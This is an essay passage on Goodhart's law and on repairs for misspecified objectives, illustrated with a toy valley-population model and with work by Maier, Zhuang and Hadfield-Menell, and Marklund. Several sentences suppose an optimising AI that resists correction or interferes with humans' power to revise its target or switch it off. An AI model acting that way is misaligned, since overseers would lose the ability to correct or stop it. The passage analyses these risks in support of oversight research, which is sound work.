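Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance. An AI system departs from its developer's intentions because its target is incomplete, its data are limited, it can't represent every possible solution, and it may not find the best one it can represent. Without a precise description of these departures, a developer can't tell which are dangerous. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation, because a capable system that had passed the point of failure might resist correction.

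This is a good reason for caution where mistakes are irreversible. But if nobody can locate the point of failure, it is also hard to know where to set the limit. Maier and colleagues think severe failure is plausibly the default under strong pressure. That goes further than the proofs about Goodhart's law, since in some of them the goal still reaches its maximum.

### Letting people change the target

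People can revise the target as they see its effects, instead of choosing a stopping point in advance. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, a human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the target, replace it or switch the robot off.

An off switch alone guarantees very little. In the worst case, the robot could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its target before a human next checks on it, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

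Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for its target. The human should then target the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. On the website, a small increase in revenue or engagement at first adds seven times as much utility per unit of resources as the same increase in variety or well-being, so the human should start by targeting revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, no trade between them raises utility, and the human should switch the robot off. Utility is then 20, whereas the same target lowered it to 14.1 when nobody intervened.

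The human can do even better by combining revision with a ban on changing omitted attributes. Each round, the human targets two attributes: the one where extra resources would raise utility most and the one where they would raise it least. The robot might first trade variety for revenue until both are 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It could then trade well-being for engagement and reach 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process always leads to the best possible state in their model.

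The human has to know how much each attribute matters now, which is easier than predicting how much it will matter after years of optimisation. But the robot must change the world slowly enough for the human to react, and it must not interfere with the human's ability to revise the target.

Governments often break both conditions. Indian voters were able to remove Indira Gandhi within two years, but Romanians couldn't vote their government out and lived under the abortion ban for 23 years. Population size is also slow to correct. If the valley already has 1,000 people, even a perfect new target can't bring it down to 368 without decades of small families or many early deaths.

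Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model only one human and leave the problem of combining several people's preferences for later work. Suppose the valley's residents vote on whether to let the population grow. Each newcomer reduces everyone's rations, so residents who care only about their own food will always vote no, as will newcomers once they are born. The population will therefore stay at whatever size it is when the first vote is held, whether that is 100 or 700. Parents who want larger families may vote yes, but the result still depends heavily on who is already there.

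People who can leave can get better terms without winning a vote. If a neighbouring valley offers newcomers four rations each, a ruler who wants to keep people has to match that and can support at most 250 people. The right to leave therefore works like a floor set by the best alternative. It stops working if every valley has a ruler who fills it to one ration per person, or if so many people leave that the neighbouring valley becomes just as crowded.

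Animals and future people cannot vote or leave. The present residents could exhaust the soil to eat well for a few years, and the people who inherited it would have had no say. Chickens depend entirely on humans to change the breeder's target, as happened when breeders began selecting for better legs. Anyone who speaks for either group has to judge what would be good for them, which brings back the problem of measuring welfare.

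Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI system could keep learning what people want while it works. People could comment on what it does, and it could ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. The researchers leave open when this would be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### What each repair requires people to know

| Repair | Result in the valley | What somebody must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
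| Maximise total welfare | 368 people at 1 | How to measure welfare, and which level counts as zero |
| Maximise average welfare | 1 person at 6.91 | How to measure welfare, and whom to include |
| Set a floor of two rations | 500 people at 0.69 | What needs a floor, how high it should be, and how bad harvests can get |
| Help the worst off | 1 person at 6.91 | Who belongs to the population, and who is worst off |
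| Limit optimisation pressure | Depends on when the ruler stops | When further gains in the target start to do harm |
| Let residents revise the target | Depends on when they first vote | How quickly harm can happen, and how to keep the power to intervene |

The floor is the easiest of these repairs to check, because an inspector can count rations without knowing how anyone feels. Revising the target requires the least foresight, but only people who already exist can do it, and some harm may be permanent by the time they act.

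Some repairs can compensate for errors in others. A ruler who maximises total welfare using a survey that overstates each person's welfare by one point will fill the valley with 1,000 people at a welfare of 0. If the ruler must also guarantee everyone at least two rations, the population stops at 500. With an accurate survey, the population would stop at 368 and this minimum would have no effect, so whoever sets it doesn't need to know whether the survey is wrong.
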